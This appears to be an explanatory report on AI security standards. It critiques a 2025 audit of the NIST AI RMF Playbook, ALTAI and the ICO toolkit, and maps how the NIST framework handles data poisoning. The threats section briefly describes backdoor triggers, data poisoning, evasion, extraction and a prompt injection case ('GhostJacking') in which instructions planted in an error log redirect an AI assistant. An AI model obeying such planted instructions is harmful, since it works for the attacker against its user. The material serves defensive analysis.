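# Gaps in AI security standards: missing countermeasures, vague terms, unenforceable controls and third-party components

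## AI standards, AI-specific threats and the three defects

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements, definitions or methods, so that different people can build, buy and inspect things on the same terms. Standards exist for screw threads and for managing computer security, and in recent years governments and standards bodies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI), including its security. An AI system runs on ordinary computers and inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, but it also has weaknesses of its own. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, or give it an input that causes an error.

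Critics say the new documents offer no countermeasure (a way to prevent, detect or limit a named attack) for many of these attacks. A 2025 audit counted 136 security concerns. The critics blame vague terms, controls (safeguards that a standard asks an organisation to put in place) that nobody can enforce, and thin guidance on third-party models, datasets and services. Whether the complaint is fair depends largely on the type of document.

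### Five kinds of document

Voluntary frameworks are the loosest of the documents that people call "AI standards". They list outcomes to aim for and let users decide how to achieve them. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes guidance but does not regulate. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security guide from the American non-profit MITRE, quotes NIST's description of the framework as meant "for voluntary use". No outsider inspects the users of a framework. A company that ignores one breaks no rule, unless a customer has written it into a contract or a legislature has tied some benefit to it.

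The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, published in 2020 by experts appointed by the European Commission, turns general aims into questions that an organisation answers about itself. The organisation faces no penalty for flattering answers.

Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, what they record and how they correct mistakes. Committees of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC write them, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. The drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2021) give all such standards the same clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions, so a firm already certified for information security will find the AI standard familiar. Separate certification companies, not ISO or IEC, audit organisations and issue certificates, usually under the supervision of a national accreditation body. A firm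 that fails the audit gets no certificate and may lose customers who wanted one. The certificate covers only the organisation's processes, so a well-run organisation can still ship a vulnerable model.

A technical specification contains requirements for a product or for how its makers design, test and maintain it. (ISO and the European telecommunications body ETSI also use the term for a type of publication with a lighter approval procedure.) Technical committees at such bodies write these specifications. By default, nobody checks whether anyone follows them. Ignoring one has consequences only if a buyer demands a test report or a regulator adopts the text.

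Harmonised standards are the type of standard closest to law. The European Commission asks one of the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard in support of a particular EU law and, if satisfied with the result, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities cannot fine a company for departing from the standard, only for breaking the law, but a company that does depart from it has to show by its own means that it meets the law. A conformity assessment verifies that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Depending on the product, either the maker or an independent body designated by a government carries out the assessment.

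A voluntary framework is not meant to be enforced, so its lack of an inspector is not a defect. It can still fail as guidance if a willing user cannot work out what to do.

### "Shall" and "should"

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. ISO/IEC (2004) define "should" to mean that a course of action is "preferred but not necessarily required". An organisation can therefore skip every "should" in a standard and still claim to conform to it, and an auditor cannot fail it for doing so. KAN (2015), a German commission for workplace safety in standards, urged committees to choose these verbs carefully because a careless choice leaves users unintended room for interpretation.

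However, a requirement that uses "shall" can still demand very little. If a clause says a company "shall consider" the risk of data theft, a company that considers the risk and does nothing has conformed. "Shall" also does not make a voluntary document compulsory. It binds only those who choose to claim conformity or whose contracts require them to.

### From "AI" to "SI" in American documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in reports, websites, letters and other documents that are not law. The meaning is the same. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition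 of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That definition includes ordinary software such as spam filters. Giella notes that the technology industry usually uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but it does not have that meaning in NIST titles.

According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, existing statutes, regulations, contracts and publications stay as they are until they are amended. The AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old title even on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified the day after the order. New documents use the order's new term, including NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The NIST centre inviting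 comments on the latter, until recently called CAISI, now uses the name CAISSI.

Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all. The equivalence may also be temporary, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI. The lawyers at Wiley worry that federal wording could diverge from that of international standards and state laws.

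### The threats

An AI-specific threat is an attack that works through a model's training data, inputs, outputs or weights, and not only through ordinary software flaws. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, is the usual reference for the vocabulary. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition for comment in November, and that draft deals with "SI systems".

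Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, if an email service trains its spam filter on users' reports, a spammer can open a few thousand accounts and mark their own spam as "not spam" so that the filter lets it through. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* covers this technique, called label flipping, and a subtler one called clean-label poisoning, in which the examples themselves cause the harm. Because every label is correct in clean-label poisoning, checking only the labels won't detect it.

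A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face-recognition lock might work perfectly for all of a building's staff but also open for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights. Ordinary accuracy tests are of little use for finding backdoors because the testers don't know the trigger.

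In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input rather than the model, so that the model produces the wrong output. In August 2026, SC Media's *Artificial Intelligence* news page reported on printed patterns that make objects invisible to surveillance cameras.

Extraction attacks copy a model or recover its training data. A customer of a paid model can send it a very large number of questions and train a cheap copy on the answers. A persistent user of a hospital's chatbot may get it to repeat a record from its training text. Kressel and colleagues therefore draw the strict conclusion that once a model has changed through exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model as sensitive information too. On this view, a team that copied the hospital's model onto a poorly protected test machine would be moving patient records there.

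Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. The same SC Media page describes "GhostJacking", an attack that researchers demonstrated at the hacker conference DEF CON. The attacker puts instructions in an error log, and an AI assistant reads them when a programmer asks it to investigate a fault. Researchers still disagree about whether any defence against prompt injection is reliable.

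The last threat is tampered third-party components. A third-party component is a model, dataset, software library or hosted service that the builder of a system did not make. A small firm might download a free speech-recognition model from a public repository, unaware that an attacker has replaced it with a backdoored version. Kressel and colleagues observe that training a large language model costs so much that most organisations will acquire one instead, with "little or no method of determining the risks" of running it.

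Patching and access control, the usual computer security remedies, do not remove these threats. A patch replaces faulty lines of code, but the bad behaviour in a poisoned model is spread over its weights. Engineers have to find and remove the bad data and retrain the model, or else adjust the model and test for any remaining bad behaviour, which the tests may miss. Evasion works even on a model that nobody has sabotaged, because it exploits the imperfect cues that a model learns from a finite set of examples.

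Access control determines who may use a system and what they may do in it. It helps by limiting how many people can write to the training data and so poison it, slowing down extraction with a cap on queries, and preventing an attacker from using an assistant to send money if the assistant lacks permission to do so. But the attackers in most of these examples used channels that had to stay open, such as the "not spam" button, the camera's field of view, the question box or the error log.

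NIST has warned developers and users that there is no foolproof method of protecting AI systems, SecurityWeek reported. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which in the agency's view supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. If that view is right, a standard that requires a company to secure its model only once, before release, is inadequate. Kressel and colleagues add that assessors trained on conventional systems may not think to look for AI-specific threats.

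### The three defects

An ambiguous specification is a requirement whose key term has no definition or threshold, so users can read it differently. An unenforceable control is worded so that no one can tell whether it has been met, or requires something no one has the power to check. The third defect is a lack of direction on third-party components, where a standard mentions them but gives users nothing definite to do. The sentences below are invented.

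| Defect | Defective text | Repaired text |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous specification | "The model shall be adequately robust against altered images." | "Under the attacks listed in Annex B, the model shall misclassify no more than 5% of the test images." |
| Unenforceable control | "The organisation shall review its models regularly." | "The organisation shall review each model every 90 days and keep the record for three years." |
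| Lack of direction on third-party components | "The organisation shall consider risks from third-party models." | "Before using a third-party model, the organisation shall record its source and version, verify the supplier's digital signature, and run the tests in Annex C." |

The term "adequately robust" is so vague that one firm can test its model with random noise added to images, another can use the strongest attack in the literature, and both can truthfully declare their models adequately robust. A requirement that specifies a threshold may set the wrong one, but people can at least dispute it.

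"Regularly" is also ambiguous, and these defects often occur together. The 90-day figure removes the ambiguity, and the record gives an auditor something to inspect. Neither gives the auditor a right of entry, which has to come from a law, a contract or a certification scheme, so better drafting can only partly fix an unenforceable control.

The third repair also has limits. A valid digital signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but the signature will be valid even if the supplier's training data was poisoned. The sentence therefore also includes tests, though these can miss a backdoor.

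Drafters have reasonable grounds for vague wording. A framework for banks, toy makers and hospitals can hardly set one error rate for all of them, a list of attacks goes out of date, and an interval of 90 days is far too long for a model retrained every week. Drafters can address some of these problems by requiring each organisation to set its own interval, record it and keep to it, which the word "regularly" does not do.

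Some practitioners want more precise standards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Its agenda includes technical standards with measurable security baselines, harmonised terminology, and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments and audits to AI laboratories and would gain from such standards. They disclose this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The agenda is good evidence of what people in the field want, but does not show whether any particular standard is defective.

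For that one has to read the standards, with the same questions each time:

1. Which AI-specific threats does the document name, and does it give a countermeasure for each?
2. Do its decisive terms have definitions or thresholds?
3. Who can check compliance, and what happens to an organisation that falls short?
4. What must an organisation do about third-party components?

A bare "no" or "nobody" is not always a fault. When the question is who can check, "nobody" is the intended answer for a voluntary framework. It would be a serious fault in a harmonised standard, because companies rely on such standards to show that they have obeyed the law.

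## The 2025 audit that counted 136 security concerns

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan, Yazdinejad and two colleagues at the University of Guelph in Canada tried to quantify the critics' complaint. They state it in their introduction, writing that existing documents "lack robust countermeasures for AI-specific threats" and suffer from vague definitions, unenforceable controls and too little guidance on third-party components. They had five people read three well-known documents line by line, which produced the 136 concerns, and devised four metrics to score the result. They report in the abstract that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

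The readers found some real vagueness, but the metrics are much weaker than that finding. Three of the four do not measure what their names suggest, and the 69.23% figure is not the share of risks left unaddressed.

### The three documents

The American document was NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework that suggests actions for achieving each of the framework's outcomes. Madhavan and colleagues often call it "NIST AI RMF 1.0", which is the name of the framework itself.

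The European one was the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The European Commission set up a group of 52 experts in 2018, and more than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of an early version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The final questions cover seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. The security questions, under "technical robustness and safety", prompt developers to consider attacks such as data poisoning and evasion but leave the choice of defence to them. According to the website for the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, organisations should pick the questions that suit their system and add others as they see fit. After the trial, the experts also cut back on adjectives they considered "open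 to interpretation".

The British document was the *AI and data protection risk toolkit*, a spreadsheet from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It is meant to reduce the risks that an organisation's AI systems pose to people's rights and freedoms. At the launch, an ICO policy officer said it helps organisations comply with data protection rules, according to UKAuthority's *ICO unveils AI data protection risk toolkit*. Madhavan and colleagues date the toolkit to 2020, but Halford (2022), in *The ICO launches an AI and data protection risk toolkit*, reported that version 1.0 launched in May 2022, after two trial versions in 2021.

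The audit's appendix is also wrong about how authorities enforce the European and British documents. It lists fines and restrictions on the use of AI as penalties for not complying with ALTAI, which has no penalties. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that the list was not mandatory and had no self-certification scheme. The EU's later AI Act does provide for fines, but it is a separate text. For the toolkit, the appendix cites a £7.5 million fine on the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The ICO can fine a company for breaking data protection law, but not for failing to use the toolkit. EM Law (2022) describes the toolkit as voluntary and adds that using it does not replace the formal impact assessment that the law sometimes requires.

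These mistakes affect the argument, because a vague sentence in a voluntary document does not let a company escape any obligation.

### A method borrowed from compulsory standards

The 2025 audit took its method from *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), which audited three older American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the card industry's rules for payment data, and part of the electricity industry's security rules. Six researchers assumed that an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing more, then looked for what could still go wrong. They found 148 issues, 81 of them in the tax rules.

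Some of these concerns were well founded. The tax rules told organisations to review their access policies after any "significant change" without defining one, so a reviewer could call every change insignificant and skip the review. The same rules required guards and badge checks wherever people handled tax data, which, read literally, included the homes of remote staff. Stevens and colleagues classed this requirement as unenforceable because inspectors would have had to visit those homes.

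The researchers also asked four compliance experts to review 49 of the 148 issues. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cyber defence agency and could look for the problems on a live network.

Reading these standards literally made sense because auditors do the same. All four experts had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists. Three auditors did this with the tax rules in New York in early 2018, after the city's compliance team had spent about four months preparing. Penalties could also be heavy. One assessor told the researchers that fines under the card industry's rules run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the company fixes the fault.

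None of this holds for the three AI documents. NIST describes its Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". Madhavan and colleagues still kept the assumption of literal compliance, and their results depend on it.

### How the audit worked

The study ran from May 2023 to May 2024. The five readers came from universities, government and industry, and were recruited through LinkedIn and professional networks. None was an author of the paper. Each read the documents alone and recorded every provision that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. The readers then compared notes and dropped any concern they could not agree on. They jointly assigned a cause, a probability and a severity to each remaining concern.

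To check consistency, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random marking. The audit's values were 0.84 for the toolkit, 0.88 for the Playbook and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above the usual threshold of 0.8. At 0.90, the readers disagreed about a tenth as much as chance would predict. These values show good agreement if the researchers calculated them before discarding the disputed concerns. They do not say whether they did, and calculating alpha afterwards would have raised the figures. Either way, alpha shows only that the readers marked the same passages, and five people with the same instructions can make the same mistake.

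Four outside experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious. They mainly assessed whether an organisation that followed the document strictly, with no other measures, would be vulnerable. A concern was kept if at least three of the four agreed. The experts rejected 12: nine from the Playbook, two from the toolkit and one from ALTAI.

Unlike Stevens and colleagues, the Guelph researchers do not report how many concerns the experts saw, or how many they confirmed and how many they only found plausible. They write that the experts confirmed most of the concerns about ALTAI but give no figure. The total matters because 12 rejections out of 20 would be a very bad result for the audit, while 12 out of 120 would be a fairly good one.

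### What the readers found

The readers used the four causes that Stevens and colleagues had defined: under-defined processes, data vulnerabilities, ambiguous specifications and unenforceable controls. An under-defined process lacks the instructions needed to carry it out securely, and a data vulnerability could lead to a breach of sensitive information.

| Cause | NIST Playbook | ALTAI | ICO toolkit | Total |
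|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 5 | 8 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Unenforceable control | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 78 | 28 | 30 | 136 |

The largest group is the easiest to dispute, since voluntary guidance for every industry leaves out procedures on purpose. Still, some examples suggest that a willing user would struggle to act on the text. The readers objected to "acceptable limits" in the Playbook because it didn't define what was acceptable, and to "regular tracking" of how people interact with an AI system because it gave no frequency or method. They also objected to "state-of-the-art" data protection in ALTAI, which one company could take to mean encryption that has been routine for years and another could take to mean techniques still in the laboratory.

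Other examples are weaker. The readers faulted the ICO toolkit for saying that information should be "easily accessible and easy to understand", which they found subjective. They are right, but the phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the law that the toolkit helps people to follow. The ICO can explain the phrase or give examples, but it cannot replace the law's test with its own. The readers also objected that the toolkit suggests mapping how data flows through a system but does not mandate it, which it cannot do because it is a voluntary spreadsheet.

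An expert changed the researchers' minds about one control, the toolkit's advice that organisations consult their data protection officer about the legal basis for using personal data. The audit's readers had marked this advice as unenforceable, but the expert pointed out that an organisation could record each consultation, which would give an inspector something to check. Madhavan and colleagues accept the point in their text but still count the advice among their 12 unenforceable controls.

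The boundaries between the causes are also unclear. The readers filed "state-of-the-art" under data vulnerabilities, though the complaint is that nobody has defined the term. They filed "regular tracking" under unenforceable controls, though the phrase is also plainly ambiguous. These choices matter because two of the metrics depend on how many concerns fall under each cause.

#### Third-party components

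The audit has no category for third-party components, so it gives no count of concerns about them. Its specific criticisms are mostly about the Playbook. The auditors found no explicit channels for third parties to report problems and no clear process for retiring a third-party model or system. They also objected that the Playbook does not define when a component "exceeds risk tolerances", so a company might keep a dangerous one in service too long. According to a summary table, the toolkit has little coverage of third-party risk, and ALTAI has no specific guidelines for auditing third parties.

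The Playbook advises organisations to evaluate third-party AI systems regularly and to decommission systems that exceed their risk tolerance, according to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by an American privacy group. A company that buys a speech-recognition model would know to evaluate it and be ready to withdraw it, but would still need to choose the tests and set the threshold for failure. The threshold is deliberately left to the company, since risk tolerance is by definition its own choice, so the lack of specified tests is the stronger criticism.

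#### The phrases in the appendix

An appendix to the audit lists "problematic statements" from the documents, five each from ALTAI and NIST's Playbook and four from the toolkit. They include "Audit AI systems periodically" from ALTAI and "Archive all system updates" from the Playbook. The appendix puts the statements in quotation marks but gives no section numbers. The five attributed to ALTAI look more like the researchers' paraphrases than direct quotations, because all five are commands and ALTAI is a list of questions.

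The appendix paraphrases NIST's guidance on resilience in a way that makes it seem vaguer than it is. It quotes NIST as asking users to "Ensure system resilience" and criticises the lack of a benchmark. The Playbook's passage on security and resilience, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, suggests measures including incident response times, the rate of anomalous events and "time-to-bypass", meaning how long an attacker needs to get past a defence. It also recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. The passage sets no pass mark, so the criticism is partly right, but it gives a security team enough detail to start work, unlike the three words quoted in the appendix.

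#### The incidents

Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the concerns with 15 named cases, but only two clearly fit this report's definition of an AI-specific threat. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to produce offensive messages in 2016. The other is research on altering images to get past automatic content filters, a form of evasion.

The rest include the Google+ exposure and Cloudbleed, a 2017 bug at the internet company Cloudflare that leaked customers' data. Both were ordinary software flaws. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Amazon's recruiting tool marked women down, and an algorithm gave British pupils grades that many thought unfair. These were serious failures, but none involved an attacker. For the theft of data from the health insurer Anthem in 2015, the paper cites a 2014 newspaper article about eBay.

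All six incidents in the discussion of NIST happened before NIST published the framework in January 2023, so they cannot show that following its advice harmed a company. They can still show that vague processes are dangerous in general.

### Reworking the metrics

The audit gives each concern a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). The risk score is the product of the two, so the maximum is 20. The four metrics combine these scores and the counts. The table shows the published values beside values calculated from the audit's own counts.

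| | NIST Playbook | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index (RSI), published | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Average Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS), published | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 ÷ number of causes | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI), published | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Sum of squared shares of the causes | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP), published | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |
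| Concerns rated high or extremely high, from the risk counts | 49 of 78 (62.8%) | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

#### Risk Severity Index

RSI = sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns

The RSI is the average risk score. It is the simplest of the four, but an average is a poor way to compare documents. A document with one catastrophic and frequent flaw, scored 20, has an RSI of 20. If it also had 19 trivial flaws scored 1 each, the document would be worse, but its RSI would fall to 1.95.

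The differences between the published values are small anyway, and they rest on judgements such as whether an event is "seldom" or "occasional".

#### Root Cause Vulnerability Score

RCVS for one cause = sum of the risk scores for that cause ÷ sum of all risk scores

Each score is the share of the total risk that comes from one cause. The individual shares could be useful. For example, NIST could benefit from knowing that half the risk in its Playbook came from under-defined processes. But the paper's comparison uses the average of the shares. Because the shares add up to 1, their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. It is 0.25 with four causes and 0.33 with three, whatever the readers find.

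Madhavan and colleagues nevertheless treat ALTAI's score of 0.33 as evidence that its weaknesses are concentrated in under-defined processes. The score only means that ALTAI's concerns fell under three causes instead of four. The experts rejected a finding that one of ALTAI's controls was unenforceable. Had they upheld it, ALTAI would have had concerns under all four causes and a better score, despite having one more defect.

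Classification decisions have the same effect. If the readers had put ALTAI's four data vulnerabilities under ambiguous specifications, where "state-of-the-art" arguably belongs, only two causes would have remained and the average would have risen to 0.50, even though ALTAI's text was the same.

#### Attack Vector Potential Index

AVPI = sum, over all causes, of (share of concerns × share of risk)

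An attack vector is a route by which an attacker gets in, and the researchers present this index as a measure of exposure to attack. No attack enters into the calculation. For each cause, the formula multiplies its share of the number of concerns by its share of the risk. These two shares are usually close, so the result is close to the sum of the squared shares. For ALTAI, with 19, 5 and 4 concerns out of 28:

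(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.46 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.51

The same sum reproduces the published values for the other two documents to two decimal places. It is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to check whether a few firms dominate a market, and here it shows whether a few causes dominate a list of concerns. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause.

A document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, while one with 400 catastrophic concerns spread evenly over the four causes would score 0.25, the best possible for four causes. The calculation therefore gives no basis for the paper's statement that ALTAI's scores represent "concrete exploitation paths".

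#### Compliance-Security Gap Percentage

CSGP = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

This formula gives the proportion of the concerns that the readers considered serious. The abstract instead describes the NIST figure as 69.23% of identified risks left "unaddressed", and the ICO toolkit figure as 80% of high-risk concerns "unresolved". The readers recorded a concern only where they thought the text had failed, so by their own account every concern on the list is unresolved, whereas the ICO description implies that the toolkit resolved 20% of its high-risk concerns.

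The CSGP also doesn't account for the risks that a document handles well, because these aren't listed. A standard that gave sound defences against 99 attacks but missed one serious attack would have a CSGP of 100%.

A summary of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* on the Cyber Science Lab website repeats the misreading by stating that NIST "fails to address 69.23%" of identified risks. The figure deserves suspicion when it appears in a policy paper or sales presentation.

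### Numbers that do not match

Even when described correctly, the published percentages don't match the audit's own counts. The 69.23% for NIST corresponds to 54 serious concerns out of 78, but the breakdown by risk level shows 49. For ALTAI, the percentage corresponds to 21 serious concerns, but the breakdown shows 17. For the toolkit, the numbers are 24 and 19.

There is a likely explanation. The paper has two rules for turning probability and severity into a risk level, a matrix and a set of formulas, and they differ in one place. The matrix rates a concern that is likely and of moderate severity as a medium risk, while the formulas rate it as high. If the researchers used the matrix for the breakdown and the formulas for the percentages, and 14 concerns fell in that one cell, all three discrepancies would disappear. (The same combination gave trouble in the older study. Stevens and colleagues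 call one likely and moderate issue a high risk and another a moderate risk.)

The table of concerns by risk level also swaps two rows, so that ALTAI appears to have 78 concerns and NIST 28. The text and the other tables have the correct figures. The discussion section includes values that appear nowhere else in the paper, such as a CSGP of 56.41% for NIST, an AVPI of 4.23 for ALTAI and an RCVS of 8.50 for ALTAI's under-defined processes. The last two are impossible because the paper's formulas cannot produce values above 1. They may be left over from an earlier draft with different definitions. The second version of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* still has the swapped rows and the stray values.

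The counts by cause add up to 136, and the slips do not affect the readers' comments on particular phrases. But the slips make the scores an unsound basis for ranking the three documents.

### Documents with other purposes

An obvious objection to the audit is that it judges documents against security requirements they were not written to meet. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect personal data. The Commission's experts wrote ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI broadly, with attacks as one topic among many.

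Madhavan and colleagues largely grant this, writing that they do not accuse the documents of failing "at their original missions". They criticise organisations that adopt such documents as makeshift security standards and then assume they are safe. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the one in the abstract, but it is about how organisations behave, which the audit did not study. Madhavan and colleagues say that many organisations use the documents this way, but they give no figures.

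Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that guidance takes on roles its writers did not intend. Stevens and colleagues found that auditors used security documents as checklists, although NIST and others had insisted that they were not meant for that. *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law meant to protect businesses from liability for data breaches if they have suitable security controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a voluntary framework has become a legal defence. The parallel with ALTAI is imperfect, since the Cybersecurity Framework is at least about security. A company that offered a completed ALTAI questionnaire as proof that its model could withstand poisoning would have a much weaker case, and the audit's warning on this point is sound.

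### The missing countermeasures

Madhavan and colleagues base the most serious part of the complaint, the lack of countermeasures, on what "recent analyses show", citing Yoshua Bengio's *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Giusella Finocchiaro's *The regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023) and Araz Taeihagh's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2021). All three are general works on public policy, and none is an obvious source for a claim about the security controls in particular standards. Taeihagh's article came out in April 2021, almost two years before NIST's framework and a year before version 1.0 of the ICO toolkit, so it cannot have covered either.

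The audit does not identify which attacks the documents leave without a countermeasure, because its readers looked for faulty sentences in the text rather than checking the text against a list of attacks. None of the four causes covers a missing countermeasure, and the results do not show how many concerns relate to poisoning, evasion or extraction. An audit of this kind would find no concerns in a blank document. Longer documents have more sentences to fault, which may be one reason why the Playbook has the most concerns. Madhavan and colleagues connect its high count with its "broader coverage".

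The experts did not recommend many countermeasures either. They mostly proposed ordinary security measures, such as encryption, access control and monitoring, which are sensible but do little against a poisoned model. For attacks on AI, the paper recommends modelling the threats and adding "robust safeguards against external inputs", which is an ambiguous specification by the audit's own criteria.

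Other projects work in the opposite direction. *Threats through use*, part of a guide by OWASP, a software security non-profit, starts with a kind of attack, lists controls against it, and notes how far existing ISO standards cover each control. Its entry on access control lists five controls in ISO 27002, a general catalogue of security measures, as covering the subject fully. It also notes a remaining risk that an attacker may qualify as an authorised user, which is easy if the model is open to the public. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, by Kressel and colleagues, likewise starts with AI-specific threats and selects controls from NIST's existing catalogue to address them.

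This approach can answer the question the Guelph audit raised. A row that lists an attack but no adequate control shows a missing countermeasure, and anyone who disagrees can point to the control that fills it. But the approach can only find gaps for attacks already on the list. A standard may also get credit for a control whose wording is too loose to be useful, and catching that takes close reading like that of the five readers. Gekker and colleagues ask for both when they say that whoever writes a security standard must settle which components need protection, which threats those components face, and what counts as adequate protection for each. Madhavan and colleagues' readers worked mainly on the last of these, without first settling the threats.

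## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The Playbook, where the audit found 78 of its 136 concerns, is a companion to NIST's shorter *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework covers far more than security. "Secure and resilient" is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety, privacy and fairness.

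### The four functions

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers who is responsible across the whole organisation, what policies exist and how much risk the leadership will accept. In Map, a team works out what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking. In Manage, the organisation decides what to do about the results, including whether to launch the system. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern, go on to Map, and then move back and forth between the functions.

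The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a finished state, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" (MAP 1.5). The subcategories are neither "shall" requirements nor "should" recommendations, and users may choose which to adopt.

### Data poisoning, function by function

Take the email service from the first section, whose spam filter spammers could poison with false "not spam" reports. If the company follows the framework conscientiously, it does roughly this:

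| Function | What the company does | What it must work out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assigns responsibilities, trains staff, and decides how often to review its risk process (GOVERN 1.5, 2.1, 2.2) | How often is often enough |
| Map | Records its risk tolerance and estimates the likelihood and size of each possible harm (MAP 1.5, 5.1) | That poisoning belongs on the list |
| Measure | Chooses metrics, starting with the most serious risks, and evaluates security (MEASURE 1.1, 2.7) | Which poisoning attacks to simulate, and what counts as a pass |
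| Manage | Decides whether to launch, then mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each serious risk (MANAGE 1.1, 1.3) | Which defences work against poisoning |

The gap in the Map row matters most, because the later functions deal with the risks that Map has identified. NIST suggests estimating harms from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. A team that reads incident reports will probably come across poisoned filters, but one that thinks mainly about expected use may not, because expected use doesn't include a spammer with a thousand fake accounts. None of the 72 subcategories mentions data poisoning, which NIST names only once, in an earlier list of common security concerns.

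Under MEASURE 1.1, a company documents the risks that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. The "cannot" is reasonable, since some risks have no good test. But the "will not" lets a company choose not to test for poisoning and still satisfy the subcategory by documenting that choice.

NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page for the Manage function, offers some countermeasures. Its four examples for machine learning and the points where users connect to it are robust models, differential privacy, authentication and throttling. Authentication (checking who a user is) and throttling (capping how much each user can do) would both slow the spammer down. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Its main use is to stop records leaking, though it can also weaken the effect of a small number of poisoned records. "Robust models" is a goal,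 and the company still has to find out how to build one. The same list includes controls on data quality, where a check on incoming spam reports would belong, but the examples there are about privacy, such as handling requests to delete data.

### MEASURE 2.7: security and resilience

Only one subcategory, MEASURE 2.7, is specifically about security. It calls for a company to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience "as identified in the MAP function", but does not specify any test, attack or required result.

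MEasure 2.6, the subcategory on safety, is stricter than MEASURE 2.7. It has the company demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that the system can fail safely. A filter that failed under attack would not satisfy MEASURE 2.7 if NIST had written it the same way. But a company that runs the attack, sees the filter fail and files a report has done everything in MEASURE 2.7. The company then decides what to do under the Manage function, where accepting the risk is one of the options.

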